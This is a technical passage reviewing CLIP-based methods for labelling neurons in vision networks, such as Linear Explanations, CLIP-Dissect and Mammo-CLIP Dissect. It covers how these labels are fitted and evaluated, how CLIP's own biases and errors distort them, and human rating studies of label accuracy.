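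In an invented example, the network gets 40,000 images right and has a total loss of 50,000. Without the unit, it misclassifies one more image, whose loss rises from 0.5 to 1.5. The impact on that image is (1/40,000 + 1/50,000)/2, or 0.0000225.

Oikarinen and Weng calculated the top images' share by summing the absolute values of the impacts on these images and dividing by the same sum over all images.

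| Top images | First layer | Last block | All units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 2.01% | 1.52% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 2.74% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

MILAN describes a unit from 15 images, and SoftWPMI uses 100. Each of those 100 images has about 7.6 times the impact of an average image, but together they account for only 1.52% of the unit's impact. The top 10% of images account for less than a third of it.

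The figures probably understate the importance of top images, because zero isn't a neutral value for these units. Many are slightly active on almost every image, and the next layer's offsets compensate for that. Setting a unit to zero therefore disrupts the next layer even on images unrelated to what the unit detects. Oikarinen and Weng avoid this in a later test by replacing the activation with its average.

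The finding also doesn't apply directly to sparse autoencoder features. If a feature is inactive on 99% of images, setting it to zero has no effect on those images, so the top 1% of images must account for its entire impact.

### Turning SigLIP scores into probabilities

A weighted list needs a number for how likely each concept is to be present in each image. Oikarinen and Weng offer two sources. One is human annotation, such as ImageNet's class labels. The other is SigLIP, whose cosine similarities they convert into probabilities with a sigmoid $\sigma$:

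$$P_{i,j}=\sigma\big(a\cos(x_i,t_j)+ab\big)$$

This is the sigmoid score introduced earlier for image $x_i$ and concept $t_j$, where $a$ is the scale and $ab$ is the offset. A cosine of $-b$ gives a probability of 0.5.

Oikarinen and Weng fitted $a$ and $b$ to ImageNet's labels and broader categories from WordNet. A photograph of a golden retriever therefore also counts as showing a dog and an animal, so the fit rewards high probabilities for several concepts at once.

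The sigmoid matters here because a regression adds up each concept's contribution. Suppose a unit's activation rises by 2 whenever a dog is present. In a picture of a dog beside a sled, a softmax would split the probability between "dog" and "sled", and the regression would predict a rise of only about 1.

The evidence for this choice is indirect. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced SigLIP with one of OpenAI's CLIP models, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations fell from 0.377 to 0.324. But they consider this CLIP model weaker in general, so its softmax training may explain only part of the drop.

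Two fitted numbers also can't correct errors in the scores of individual words, because they apply to every concept alike. A word that SigLIP scores too low on all images still gets probabilities that are too low, and the order of the images for each word stays the same.

### Fitting the list

The remaining steps find a few concepts whose probabilities predict the unit's activations. Oikarinen and Weng split the probing images at random, using 70% for fitting, 10% for choosing concepts and 20% for testing. The SigLIP version uses 8,438 concepts from the network's class names, Broden's concept names and a list of common nouns. It leaves out any concept that doesn't clearly appear in at least a few of the images.

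The first step is a sparse regression. With $P$ as the table of probabilities and $q_k$ as the activation vector, it looks for weights $w$ that minimise

$$\|Pw-q_k\|_2^2+\lambda\Big(\tfrac{1-\eta}{2}\|w\|_2^2+\eta\|w\|_1\Big)$$

The first term is the squared prediction error. The rest is a penalty on large weights, with $\eta=0.99$, so nearly all of it falls on the sum of the weights' sizes. This kind of penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. Oikarinen and Weng still found it hard to get down to about five concepts reliably this way, so they use the weights only to guide a greedy search:

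1. Take the 10 remaining concepts with the highest weights.
2. Add each one in turn to the concepts already chosen, fit a small regression without the penalty, and measure how well its predictions correlate with the activations on the images set aside for choosing.
3. Keep the concept that gives the highest correlation, provided it raises the correlation by more than 0.02. Discard any concept that fails to do so.
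4. Repeat until the list has 10 concepts or no candidate helps enough.

Because the search starts from the highest weights, it will rarely try a concept that lowers the activation. The lists therefore show what activates a unit but not what suppresses it. The search also never retries a discarded concept, even one that would have helped in combination with a concept added later.

The search mainly adjusts the length of the list to the unit. For SigLIP lists, taking the five concepts with the largest weights and refitting them gave almost the same average correlation as the search, which used 4.68 concepts on average (both correlations round to 0.377). For lists from human labels, this shortcut was slightly better even with four concepts (0.296, compared with 0.292 for the search, which used 4.37 on average).

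For one ResNet-50 unit, the result is

$$4.02\cdot\text{seafood}+3.81\cdot\text{crustacean}+3.47\cdot\text{wind instrument}+0.44$$

where each name stands for the probability of that concept. A photograph with probabilities of 0.9 for both "seafood" and "crustacean" and 0 for "wind instrument" has a predicted activation of about 7.5. A trumpet with a probability of 0.9 for "wind instrument" alone gets about 3.6, and a picture of none of these things gets 0.44. CLIP-Dissect labelled this unit "lobster", which covers only the first role.

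"Seafood" and "crustacean" usually appear together, so neither concept's weight measures what it contributes alone. Weights from SigLIP are often larger than weights from human labels for similar concepts, because the two sources assign different probabilities to the same pictures.

This takes about 4 seconds per unit on one Tesla V100 GPU, after about 30 minutes of processing the images with SigLIP. At that rate, a dictionary of 65,536 sparse autoencoder features would take about three days, compared with roughly an hour for CLIP-Dissect.

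### Units with different roles at different activation levels

Unit 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 shows why the lower activations matter. Oikarinen and Weng divided its activation range into eight equal parts and counted the images of each class in each part. Snow and skiing dominate at high activations, while dogs and similar animals dominate at lower ones. The weighted list from human labels starts with "snowmobile" (2.78), "ski" (2.60) and "sled" (1.97). CLIP-Dissect, MILAN and Network Dissection describe only the top activations, so their descriptions leave out the dogs.

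Oikarinen and Weng treat these as two separate roles. The roles may have a common origin, though, because ImageNet has a dog sled class whose photographs show both dogs and snow. Unit 140, by contrast, responds to one broad subject, birds, and different kinds of birds activate it to different levels.

Examining the top images more closely might not reveal the dogs. *DUNE*, for example, assumes that every role appears among the image regions that activate a unit most. This works for a unit that responds equally strongly to mushrooms and water towers, but for unit 136 the method would have to include enough regions to reach the lower activations.

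A weighted list can also show that snow activates a unit more strongly than dogs do, whereas the logical formula "snow OR dog" treats the unit as either active or inactive. But a weighted sum predicts a higher activation when both concepts appear in one picture than when only one does, which may be wrong for a unit that needs only one of them.

### Testing a description by simulation

Oikarinen and Weng test a description by using it to predict the unit's activations on new images. They call this simulation and adapted it from work on language models. For each image, a second, larger SigLIP model estimates the probability of each concept in the description, and the weighted sum of these probabilities is the predicted activation. They treat a one-word description as a list with one concept. Because the image embeddings can be reused, the test can cover 10,000 ImageNet images per unit, whereas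 the earlier work used 5 to 10 text excerpts.

The simplest score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The table gives averages over all units in the layer before the classifier or, for the two vision transformers (ViT), over the hidden neurons of the last block.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect | List from human labels | List from SigLIP | Concepts per SigLIP list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
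| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.187 | 0.292 | 0.377 | 4.68 |
| ResNet-18 (Places365) | 0.221 | 0.339 | 0.437 | 4.25 |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-100) | 0.230 | 0.433 | 0.497 | 6.08 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.172 | 0.324 | 0.349 | 1.82 |
| ViT-L/32 (ImageNet) | 0.055 | 0.188 | 0.218 | 1.51 |

On ResNet-50, Network Dissection scored 0.124 and MILAN 0.092. The SigLIP lists scored highest on every network, though part of their lead may come from errors that the two SigLIP models share. The SigLIP lists also draw on more concepts than the lists from human labels, and some of the human labels are names that a model may not recognise, such as "leporid" for rabbits and their relatives.

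These correlations are still modest. A correlation of 0.377 means a straight-line prediction accounts for about 14% of the variation in a unit's activations, compared with about 3.5% for CLIP-Dissect.

Scores also vary widely around these averages. Oikarinen and Weng found correlations above 0.9 for some hidden neurons in the transformers, but for none in the convolutional networks. Other hidden neurons never activate, including 5% of those tested in ViT-B/16. In that model's last block, the SigLIP lists scored 0.349 on the hidden neurons but only 0.146 on the individual numbers that the block outputs, which there is less reason to expect to line up with single concepts.

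Early layers are harder to describe. In the first block of ResNet-50, the average was 0.231 for SigLIP lists and 0.067 for CLIP-Dissect. Like CLIP-Dissect, Linear Explanations uses whole-image scores and ignores location. Oikarinen and Weng point out that one could fit the same regression to image regions, though this would take more computation.

A stricter test puts the predictions back into the network. It replaces the unit's activation with the predicted one, after adjusting the scale, and measures how much the network's loss changes on each image. The score compares this with the change from fixing the unit at its average activation:

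$$1-\frac{\sum_x |L_{\text{predicted}}(x)-L_{\text{original}}(x)|}{\sum_x |L_{\text{average}}(x)-L_{\text{original}}(x)|}$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the unit's average scores 0. In the last block of ResNet-50, the SigLIP lists scored 0.073, the lists from human labels 0.043 and CLIP-Dissect 0.022. Even the best lists therefore reduced the disturbance by only about 7% compared with predicting the average.

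Oikarinen and Weng give three possible reasons for the low scores: the descriptions are poor, the SigLIP model that makes the predictions is poor, or the units have no simple description. They believe the third explains much of the problem. If so, better labelling methods will help less than better units, such as sparse autoencoder features.

### A short label or a complete one

A list of five concepts has a somewhat unfair advantage over a single word, so *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation test with Linear Explanations limited to one concept. An earlier version, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), also includes longer logical formulas. The table combines these results with the scores for the full lists.

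| Description | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect, one word | 0.190 | 0.185 |
| Linear Explanations (SigLIP), one concept | 0.241 | 0.297 |
| Linear Explanations (SigLIP), full list | 0.377 | 0.349 |
| Clustered logical formulas, 15 concepts | 0.151 | 0.057 |

About two thirds of the advantage over CLIP-Dissect on ViT-B/16 comes from choosing a better single concept, while on ResNet-50 nearly three quarters comes from the additional concepts. This fits the lengths of the lists, which typically have four or five concepts for a ResNet-50 unit and one or two for a transformer neuron.

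Adding more concepts to a description doesn't help much by itself. The clustered formulas, which describe five parts of the activation range separately, use 15 concepts but scored lower than one word from CLIP-Dissect. They rely on Broden's concepts, which include few of the animal species that ImageNet networks distinguish. The method is also designed for activation maps, which the transformer neurons in this test don't have.

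One-concept lists made from human labels scored 0.179 on ResNet-50, slightly below CLIP-Dissect, so fitting the whole activation range is not enough to produce a better short label when the available concepts are too limited.

A longer list takes more effort to read and check. In the 2026 study, it cost $2.16 to have people judge one concept for one unit, so checking every concept on a typical ResNet-50 list would cost about $10 per unit. Oikarinen and Weng call their lists easy to comprehend but don't test whether people can use them to predict a unit's behaviour.

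A reasonable compromise is to use one concept for most units and a full list where it adds a lot. The greedy search already allows this to some extent, since raising its threshold above 0.02 shortens the lists. Another option is to look first for units with several roles, and *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) proposes an index for ranking them before more intensive analysis.

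### Why generated pictures favour narrower labels

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (CSP) compares several labelling methods. Linear Explanations had the highest correlation scores on real images, but images generated from CSP's labels activated the units more strongly. Both scores use only one label per unit, so they don't count the additional concepts that Linear Explanations provides. They also favour labels of different levels of generality.

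In an invented example, a unit has an activation of 8 on thatch palms, 4 on other palms and 0 on everything else. Of 1,000 probing images, 5 show thatch palms and 45 show other palms, and a generator prompted for a "palm" draws the two kinds in the same proportions.

| Label | Average activation on generated pictures | Correlation on the 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| thatch palm | 8.0 | 0.55 |
| palm | 4.4 | 0.96 |

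CSP labelled one ResNet-50 unit "thatch palm", while Linear Explanations labelled it "palm". "Thatch palm" describes the unit's strongest activations but leaves out 45 images that also activate it. Generated pictures of thatch palms can't reveal this omission because they include no other palms.

The same bias hides roles that a label leaves out. If a unit responds to snow and dogs, pictures of snowmobiles may activate it strongly, and the label "snowmobile" would get a good score even though it leaves out dogs. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues deleted half of the images marked as showing the correct concept to test whether various measures penalise this kind of omission. Correlation fell for 99% of units, but the difference in average activation between images with and without the concept fell for only 60%. That difference is closely related to the generated-picture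 score.

Generated pictures can still expose real mistakes by Linear Explanations. The method labelled one ResNet-101 unit "jade green", but pictures of that label reached only 4% of the unit's highest activation. Pictures of "miniature golf", which CSP chose when given extra candidates, reached 21%. The colour probably coincided with the unit's activity in the probing images but was not enough to cause it.

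Linear Explanations can also score lower on correlation, as it did for the skin-lesion features. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* attributes this to the method's settings and to how few images activated each feature. If a feature is active on 30 probing images, the 70% split leaves only about 21 of them for fitting, which is very little evidence for choosing among thousands of concepts.

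## How CLIP's own errors enter the labels

All the CLIP-based methods described so far use scores from CLIP, or a similar model such as SigLIP, as evidence of what each image shows. If those scores are wrong, a label can be wrong even when the probing images and candidate words are good. An error's effect on the label depends on how the error varies from image to image.

In this invented example, a unit detects snow. CLIP gives "picture" the same high score for every photograph. No photograph shows a wolf, but CLIP scores "wolf" higher for the snowy ones than for the rest because wolves and snow often appear together on the web.

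| Photograph | Activation | "snow" | "picture" | "wolf" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowy forest | 5 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Snowy street | 4 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Lawn | 1 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Correlation with the activations | | 0.95 | none | 1.00 |
| Average over the snowy photographs | | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

Correlation rules out "picture" because its scores never vary, but it ranks "wolf" above "snow". Averaging the scores over the top images, as SemanticLens does, rules out "wolf" but produces the label "picture". SoftWPMI's prior term largely corrects for words like "picture". SoftWPMI would also be less likely to produce the label "wolf", because it takes into account the size of the rise in a word's scores as well as its shape. But if CLIP overrates a word by enough on the images that activate a unit, no similarity function can distinguish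 the error from real evidence.

Adding photographs of wolves without snow would help correct the "wolf" label, because "wolf" would then score high on images that barely activate the unit. These photographs affect correlation but have little effect on SoftWPMI, since they are not among the unit's top 100 images. More photographs of snow wouldn't help, because CLIP would overrate "wolf" on those too.

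### The offset between image and text embeddings

One source of constant errors is the modality gap, the separation between CLIP's image and text embeddings. Bhalla and colleagues describe the two groups as separate cones. In MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs, the cosine between two images or two captions was usually well above zero, while the cosine between an image and a caption was usually close to zero.

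To see what this does to a label, write an image embedding as $\mathbf{x}=\boldsymbol{\mu}+\mathbf{x}'$, where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average embedding of a large set of images. The score for a word with embedding $\mathbf{t}$ is then

$$\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{t}=\boldsymbol{\mu}\cdot\mathbf{t}+\mathbf{x}'\cdot\mathbf{t}$$

The first term is the word's average score over the set. It is the same for every image but differs between words, so some words score higher for reasons unrelated to the unit. Correlation removes this term. SemanticLens keeps it, even after subtracting the score of an empty template. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (CSP) removes part of it. If CLIP overrates a word equally on a top image and its contrasting image, and the two images have a cosine similarity of 0.9, full subtraction leaves a tenth of the error.

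The usual remedy is mean-centring, which subtracts the average image embedding from each image and the average word embedding from each word, then rescales the results to length 1:

$$\mathbf{z}=\frac{\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{img}}{\|\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{img}\|},\qquad \mathbf{c}=\frac{\mathbf{t}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{con}}{\|\mathbf{t}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{con}\|}$$

Bhalla and colleagues needed this step because they rebuilt image embeddings from words using only positive weights, which doesn't work when the two cones lie apart. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) still use it in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* when they translate a classifier's embeddings into CLIP's space to find the concepts behind its decisions.

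Neither group tested whether centring improves unit labels, but it should help methods that average embeddings. In the snow example, subtracting each word's average score over the four photographs gives the snowy ones scores of 0.05 for "snow", 0.04 for "wolf" and 0 for "picture", so "snow" scores highest. The average has to come from suitable images. Bhalla and colleagues estimated theirs from MSCOCO, a set of everyday photographs, which would probably make it a poor correction for medical scans.

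### Things that appear together

The best-known labelling mistakes, such as "underwater" for blue, "zebra" for stripes and the missed white background, involve content that usually accompanies what the unit detects. Oikarinen and Weng give more examples from the first block of ResNet-50, where CLIP-Dissect labelled at least four units "snorkeling". MILAN described three of these units as responding to blue or green objects.

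Some of these errors come from treating everything in the top images as a possible cause of the activation, rather than from CLIP itself. If the top images really show underwater scenes, "underwater" should score highly. Human annotators chose the same label.

CLIP makes the problem worse by favouring the main object in a picture. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) compares the ten categories that CLIP recognised best with the ten it recognised worst. The best were prominent or not closely tied to other categories, while the worst were inconspicuous or tend to appear alongside something more prominent. Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues (2023), in *Parts of Speech–Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models*, show an image whose embedding is dominated by "goldfish", although several other descriptions are just as accurate.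 *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) also describes a bias towards the centre of the image in the CLIP family, and uses synthetic images to separate the effect of an object's position from other influences.

A second object in an image also lowers the score of a word that describes the first. Bhalla and colleagues pasted pairs of ImageNet photographs into opposite corners of a blank image and found that the combined image's embedding was roughly 0.48 times the first photograph's embedding plus 0.45 times the second's. With these weights, a word that scores 0.27 on one photograph and 0.15 on the other would score about 0.20 on the combined image.

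These tendencies matter most for units that detect backgrounds, textures or small objects. On the images that activate such a unit, CLIP tends to score the right word too low and the name of the main object too high, so its errors correlate with the unit's activation.

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* includes unit labels that fit this pattern. SemanticLens labelled the thatch palm unit "resort area", which describes the palm's usual surroundings. For a ResNet-101 unit whose top images show landscapes with several trees, CLIP-Dissect chose "dolmen", a prehistoric stone tomb. Generated pictures of dolmens reached only 2% of the unit's highest activation, compared with 25% for "natural forest setting", which CSP chose from an extended word list. These examples can't show how much of the error comes from CLIP and how much from the images. One could find out by labelling the same units from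 the same photographs, once with CLIP's scores and once with complete human annotations.

For units that detect colours or textures, a method by Oldfield and colleagues might help. It looks for directions in CLIP's space along which adjectives vary a lot and other words vary little. If the columns of $X_{adj}$ are the embeddings of adjectives, and each $X_j$ does the same for nouns, verbs or adverbs, the method chooses perpendicular directions $W$ of length 1 that maximise

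$$(1-\lambda)\|W^\top X_{adj}\|^2-\lambda\sum_{j\neq adj}\|W^\top X_j\|^2$$

with $\lambda=1/2$. The same formula can single out nouns instead. Classifying images within the learned subspaces raised zero-shot accuracy on 14 of 15 datasets. One could compare the top images of an early unit with candidate words in the adjective subspace, where "blue" should have a better chance against "snorkeling". Oldfield and colleagues tested their method on classification and image generation, not on labelling units.

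### Written words in images

CLIP's image encoder responds to writing in images. In a well-known demonstration, attaching a paper label reading "iPad" to an apple shifted the prediction towards "iPad". Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, measured the effect on ImageNet photographs. CLIP classified 56.72% of them correctly, but only 33.04% after the researchers drew a random string of letters on each one.

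Many of these strings were nonsense, so the drop doesn't prove that CLIP treats a written word as the thing it names. In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers used pictures of the printed class names instead of the text encoder, and assigned each photograph to the class whose printed name had the most similar image embedding. This was correct for 15.58% of Places365 photographs and 10.58% of ImageNet photographs, compared with less than 0.3% for guessing. CLIP's image encoder therefore places the printed word "playground" somewhat near photographs of playgrounds.

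Materzyńska and colleagues think that CLIP learns this from the web, where products and signs often carry the name of the thing they show. If so, the effect is often harmless for labelling, because the writing on a jar of honey, for example, supports the correct label. A wrong label is likely when many of a unit's top images contain writing about something else. For example, a unit that detects cardboard boxes could get the label "banana" if most of the boxes in the probing images come from fruit shops and have that word printed on them.

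None of these experiments labelled units. The closest evidence comes from *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, which examined 512 units in the last layer of a CLIP ResNet-50 using a million web images. MILAN labelled 168 of the units "text". The paper's method found that many of these respond to a specific word, or to text about one subject, such as video games. CLIP-Dissect might label such a unit "coffee", but a reader couldn't tell from the label whether it responds to cups of coffee, to the printed word or to both. Showing the unit pictures of cups and pictures of the word separately would settle this.

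Materzyńska and colleagues also trained a projection that removes most of the information about writing and reduces CLIP's 512 numbers to 256. Accuracy on the photographs with added strings rose from 33.04% to 40.62%, about a third of the way back to the original level. Accuracy on the unaltered photographs fell from 56.72% to 50.37%. A labelling method could apply the projection before computing the concept-activation matrix, but because of this loss of accuracy, the projection would make most sense as a check on units whose top images contain a lot of writing.

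### Attributes and relations

CLIP often recognises the parts of a description but not how they belong together. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, used heat maps to show which regions of an image raise the image's CLIP score for a text. In a picture of a red square and a green circle, "a green circle" highlighted the circle, but "a green square" highlighted both shapes, though the picture had no green square. In a photograph of a dog behind a flower pot, "a dog" highlighted the dog, but "a dog behind a pot" highlighted scattered areas of the dog, the pot and the background.

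These are only a few examples. To look for a cause, the researchers also examined units in CLIP's image encoder using 500 synthetic pictures of coloured shapes. Some units responded to several attributes. One, for example, responded to circles, squares and the colour pink. Pairs of attributes that shared more units were closer together in CLIP's embeddings and easier to confuse, though the researchers call the correlation weak.

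A one-word label avoids most of this problem because it has no parts to combine. But if the embedding of "red bus" is roughly a weighted sum of the embeddings of "red" and "bus", as Bhalla and colleagues' experiment with captions suggests, the phrase will also score well on a picture of a red car beside a yellow bus. A label such as "cat in carton" may then be no better supported than the separate words "cat" and "carton". Oikarinen and Weng show their two-word labels for only two units, so it is unclear how often this error occurs in practice.

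### Social stereotypes

Image-text models also associate social groups with particular words. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) finds that bias in the embeddings of models such as CLIP carries over to the results when people use these models to find images for a text or texts for an image. *From Global to Local* (2025) finds a less direct relationship when developers connect CLIP to a language model and train the combination. After training, models built on different versions of CLIP had similar internal representations, which weakened the influence of each version's original bias.

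Labelling units is much more like retrieval, because it uses CLIP's scores directly, without further training. We can therefore reasonably expect stereotypes to reach some labels. Suppose a unit detects white medical coats, and most of the people wearing them in the probing images are women. If CLIP scores "nurse" higher for women in white coats and "doctor" higher for men, the label may be "nurse" even though the unit doesn't respond to the person's sex or job.

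A label that looks like a stereotype can also be correct, as with the "Indian person" units that Dreyer and colleagues found contributing to a classifier's "ox" class. Such a label can also come from the probing images. Bhalla and colleagues found that many of CIFAR-100's pictures of women show them in swimwear. With these pictures, a unit that responds to women might be labelled "swimwear" even if CLIP were unbiased.

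A researcher could find out which explanation applies by varying the suspected attribute and measuring the unit's response directly. For the white-coat unit, this means comparing its activations on images of men and women in the same clothes. No study has counted how many unit labels change because of CLIP's social biases.

### Specialist images and Mammo-CLIP Dissect

General versions of CLIP were trained on few mammograms and probably no radiology reports, so their scores for words like "calcification" may be close to meaningless. General language models have a similar problem. For the skin-lesion study, Bouanani and colleagues switched to GPT-5.2 because the models they had used for everyday photographs generated generic, non-medical labels.

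*Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, published in September 2025, is the most detailed attempt to solve this by replacing CLIP with a specialist model, Mammo-CLIP. The model combines an EfficientNet-B5 image encoder with a text encoder trained on clinical writing. Its developers trained it on mammograms with radiology reports from a Pittsburgh hospital, and on the public VinDr-Mammo collection, for which they generated reports from the annotations.

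The word list has 763 entries. Of these, 369 are mammography terms that two radiologists helped compile from the standard reporting vocabulary, findings recorded in VinDr-Mammo and their own suggestions. The other 394 are everyday words for materials, natural things, objects and colours, taken from the 20,000 common words. The researchers then combined different networks, labelling models and probing images.

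| Network under study | Labelling model | Probing images |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B5 trained on ImageNet | The same network with the clinical text encoder | Mammograms |
| Mammo-CLIP's image encoder | Mammo-CLIP | Mammograms |
| Classifiers built from that encoder | Mammo-CLIP | Mammograms |
| EfficientNet-B5 trained on ImageNet | General CLIP | ImageNet photographs |
| Mammo-CLIP's image encoder | General CLIP | ImageNet photographs |

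The researchers counted a concept as learned if its score reached the layer's average. With mammograms as probing images, Mammo-CLIP's encoder had learned more mammography concepts than the ImageNet network, whose last layer was associated with words like "Shih-Tzu" and "goblet". They conclude that training on mammograms produces units that match what radiologists look for.

That is plausible, but the comparison is weak because the labelling model changes along with the network. The general labelling model also combines an image encoder trained on ImageNet with a text encoder trained on medical text, and the paper doesn't describe any training to match images with texts across the two. Without such training, labels like "goblet" are very weak evidence about the network.

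The results for Mammo-CLIP's own encoder are more informative. It had learned 240 of the 369 mammography terms (65%) and 58 of the 394 everyday words (15%), or 298 of the 763 concepts in total. Excluding terms that differed only slightly from learned ones, it missed 54 mammography concepts. Of these, 24 belong to ultrasound or MRI, so missing them is a good sign. Six concern architectural distortion, a subtle disturbance of the normal tissue pattern that can indicate cancer. The researchers suspect that the training data contain too few examples of it. The method can't show whether the network fails to represent the distortion or Mammo-CLIP fails to recognise it when scoring the images.

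Individual labels often got the general subject right but the details wrong. For one unit, all five top-scoring concepts contained the word "calcification". A radiologist confirmed that three of them appeared in the unit's top five images. "Secretory calcification" did not, and identifying a "stable calcification" requires an earlier image for comparison. The implant unit had "peri-implant fluid" among its top concepts, although mammograms don't show this fluid. The researchers think that one keyword can dominate the score of a whole phrase. This is a serious limitation in medicine, where the other words may distinguish a harmless finding from a dangerous one.

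The same doubt applies to the comparison between Mammo-CLIP's encoder and the classifiers, though it is otherwise cleaner because the labelling model and the images stay the same. A classifier trained to find suspicious calcifications had seven concepts for the shape and pattern of calcifications in its last layer, up from four before training. It gained mostly benign types, such as "eggshell calcification", and lost "amorphous calcification", which is more often a sign of cancer. This could be a real and worrying change in the network, or just a stronger response to anything called a calcification.

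When general CLIP labelled the two networks using ImageNet photographs, the labels shifted towards everyday words. The researchers take this as evidence of how much the specialist labelling model matters. But they also changed the probing images, and one would expect photographs of everyday things to produce more everyday labels. Using general CLIP and Mammo-CLIP to label the same network with the same mammograms would show what the specialist model adds.

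### When CLIP labels or judges itself

That study used Mammo-CLIP to label units in Mammo-CLIP's own image encoder, and researchers often use CLIP to label CLIP's units in the same way. In *From Colors to Classes*, CLIP-Dissect labelled an average of 309 units per layer in CLIP's image encoder. This is risky because a unit in the encoder helps produce the scores that determine its label. If the unit causes an error in those scores, the error varies with the unit's activation.

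A unit in CLIP might respond to the printed word "pizza" and push the image embedding towards the text "pizza". CLIP-Dissect would probably label it "pizza". This label correctly describes the unit's effect on CLIP's output, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what the images show. SoftWPMI scores might not reveal the problem, because they compare units within a layer and needn't rise if every unit's activations agree with CLIP's image-text similarities.

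The choice of contrasting images can also be circular. Bouanani and colleagues labelled sparse autoencoder features from CLIP ViT-B/32 and used the same model's embeddings to find similar images that activate a feature weakly. If the model represents two different things as nearly the same, this search can return an unsuitable contrasting image for features that conflate them too.

A related problem arises when researchers test labels with a CLIP-like model. Suppose CLIP labels the snow unit "wolf", and the test then uses CLIP to predict which images show wolves. The predictions will be high for snowy images and will match the unit's activations, so the wrong label will score well. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng warn that using the same model for both steps may overestimate the quality of the labels, so their simulation test uses a second SigLIP model.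 Bouanani and colleagues likewise use SigLIP to test labels chosen with CLIP.

Judging the labels with a different model removes errors that are specific to one model, but not those that both models learned from similar data. *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (2024) lists the training sets of many CLIP versions, including OpenAI's own collection and LAION and DataComp, which supplied billions of image-text pairs for later versions. All three come from the web. If CLIP confuses words with things because the web is full of labelled products, as Materzyńska and colleagues suspect, a model trained on another web collection will probably do the same.

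Tests with generated pictures are more independent because they measure the unit's actual response. They still depend partly on CLIP, since Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Dreyer and colleagues used in their benchmark, encodes prompts with a CLIP text encoder. If the generator draws a prompt incorrectly, the label will usually score lower than it should, but this doesn't hide a wrong label. Pictures that include a concept's usual surroundings are a bigger concern. If the generator always draws wolves in snow, its pictures will activate the snow unit, and the wrong label "wolf" will pass this test too. Human annotations of real images don't depend on CLIP, although annotators can make some of the same mistakes, as the "underwater" unit shows.

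### Swapping the CLIP model

Repeating the labelling with another version of CLIP is a direct way to find labels that depend on one model's errors. This is easy because the network's activations stay the same and only the concept-activation matrix has to be recomputed.

Dreyer and colleagues compared several CLIP models in their benchmark. CLIP-Dissect scored highest with OpenAI's model, at 0.588, and lower with a version trained on LAION. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced SigLIP with CLIP in Linear Explanations, the average correlation fell. The choice of model affected the average quality of the labels in both cases, but neither experiment measured how many labels changed. Two models could have the same average score and still give different labels to a large share of the units.

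Such a count would need to treat near-synonyms as the same label, since a change from "bus" to "buses" doesn't matter. It would be most useful with models trained on different kinds of data, such as a general model and a medical one, because two models trained on similar web images may give the same wrong label.

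## How accurate the labels are

Researchers can check the label of an output unit against its class name, and CLIP-Dissect does well on that test. Hidden units have no class names, so researchers have instead asked people to judge the labels, used the labels to predict what the network does, and generated pictures of each label to see whether they activate the unit. These tests detect different kinds of mistakes, so a poor label can still score well on one of them.

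### Human ratings

Oikarinen and Weng chose 500 random units, 50 from each of five layers in two networks. Two evaluators looked at the ten images that most activated each unit and judged whether CLIP-Dissect's label matched them. "Yes" counted as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. Oikarinen and Weng later ran a larger study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with up to 200 units per layer. Three raters per unit scored the match from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5.

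| Layer | ResNet-18, two evaluators (0 to 1) | ResNet-50, two evaluators (0 to 1) | ResNet-18, crowd (1 to 5) | ResNet-50, crowd (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.805 | 0.815 | 3.83 | 3.90 |
| Block 1 | 0.635 | 0.670 | 3.58 | 3.48 |
| Block 2 | 0.635 | 0.550 | 3.56 | 3.41 |
| Block 3 | 0.410 | 0.640 | 3.33 | 3.38 |
| Block 4 | 0.695 | 0.695 | 3.71 | 3.50 |

The averages are 0.655 and 3.57, and the lowest scores are in the middle layers. Oikarinen and Weng summarise the first result as a good match for 65.5% of units, which is generous, because the score would still have been 0.5 if the evaluators had answered "maybe" for every unit. The two evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of units, and one said "yes" and the other "no" for only 2.4%.

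The crowdsourced average is less impressive when compared with its baseline. Oikarinen and Weng also gave the raters randomly chosen words for ten units per layer, which scored 2.61. Most random words should have scored close to 1, so the raters were either lenient or careless. CLIP-Dissect's lead of about one point still shows that its labels fit the images much better than chance.

Like FALCON's human studies, both studies are limited because the raters saw only selected images, in this case each unit's top ten. The smaller study's guidelines told raters to answer "maybe" if a label was accurate but too general. However, raters can't tell from the top images alone how general a label should be.

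This may be one reason the first layer did best. Someone who sees ten underwater photographs, for example, has no grounds to reject the label "underwater" for a unit that detects blue.

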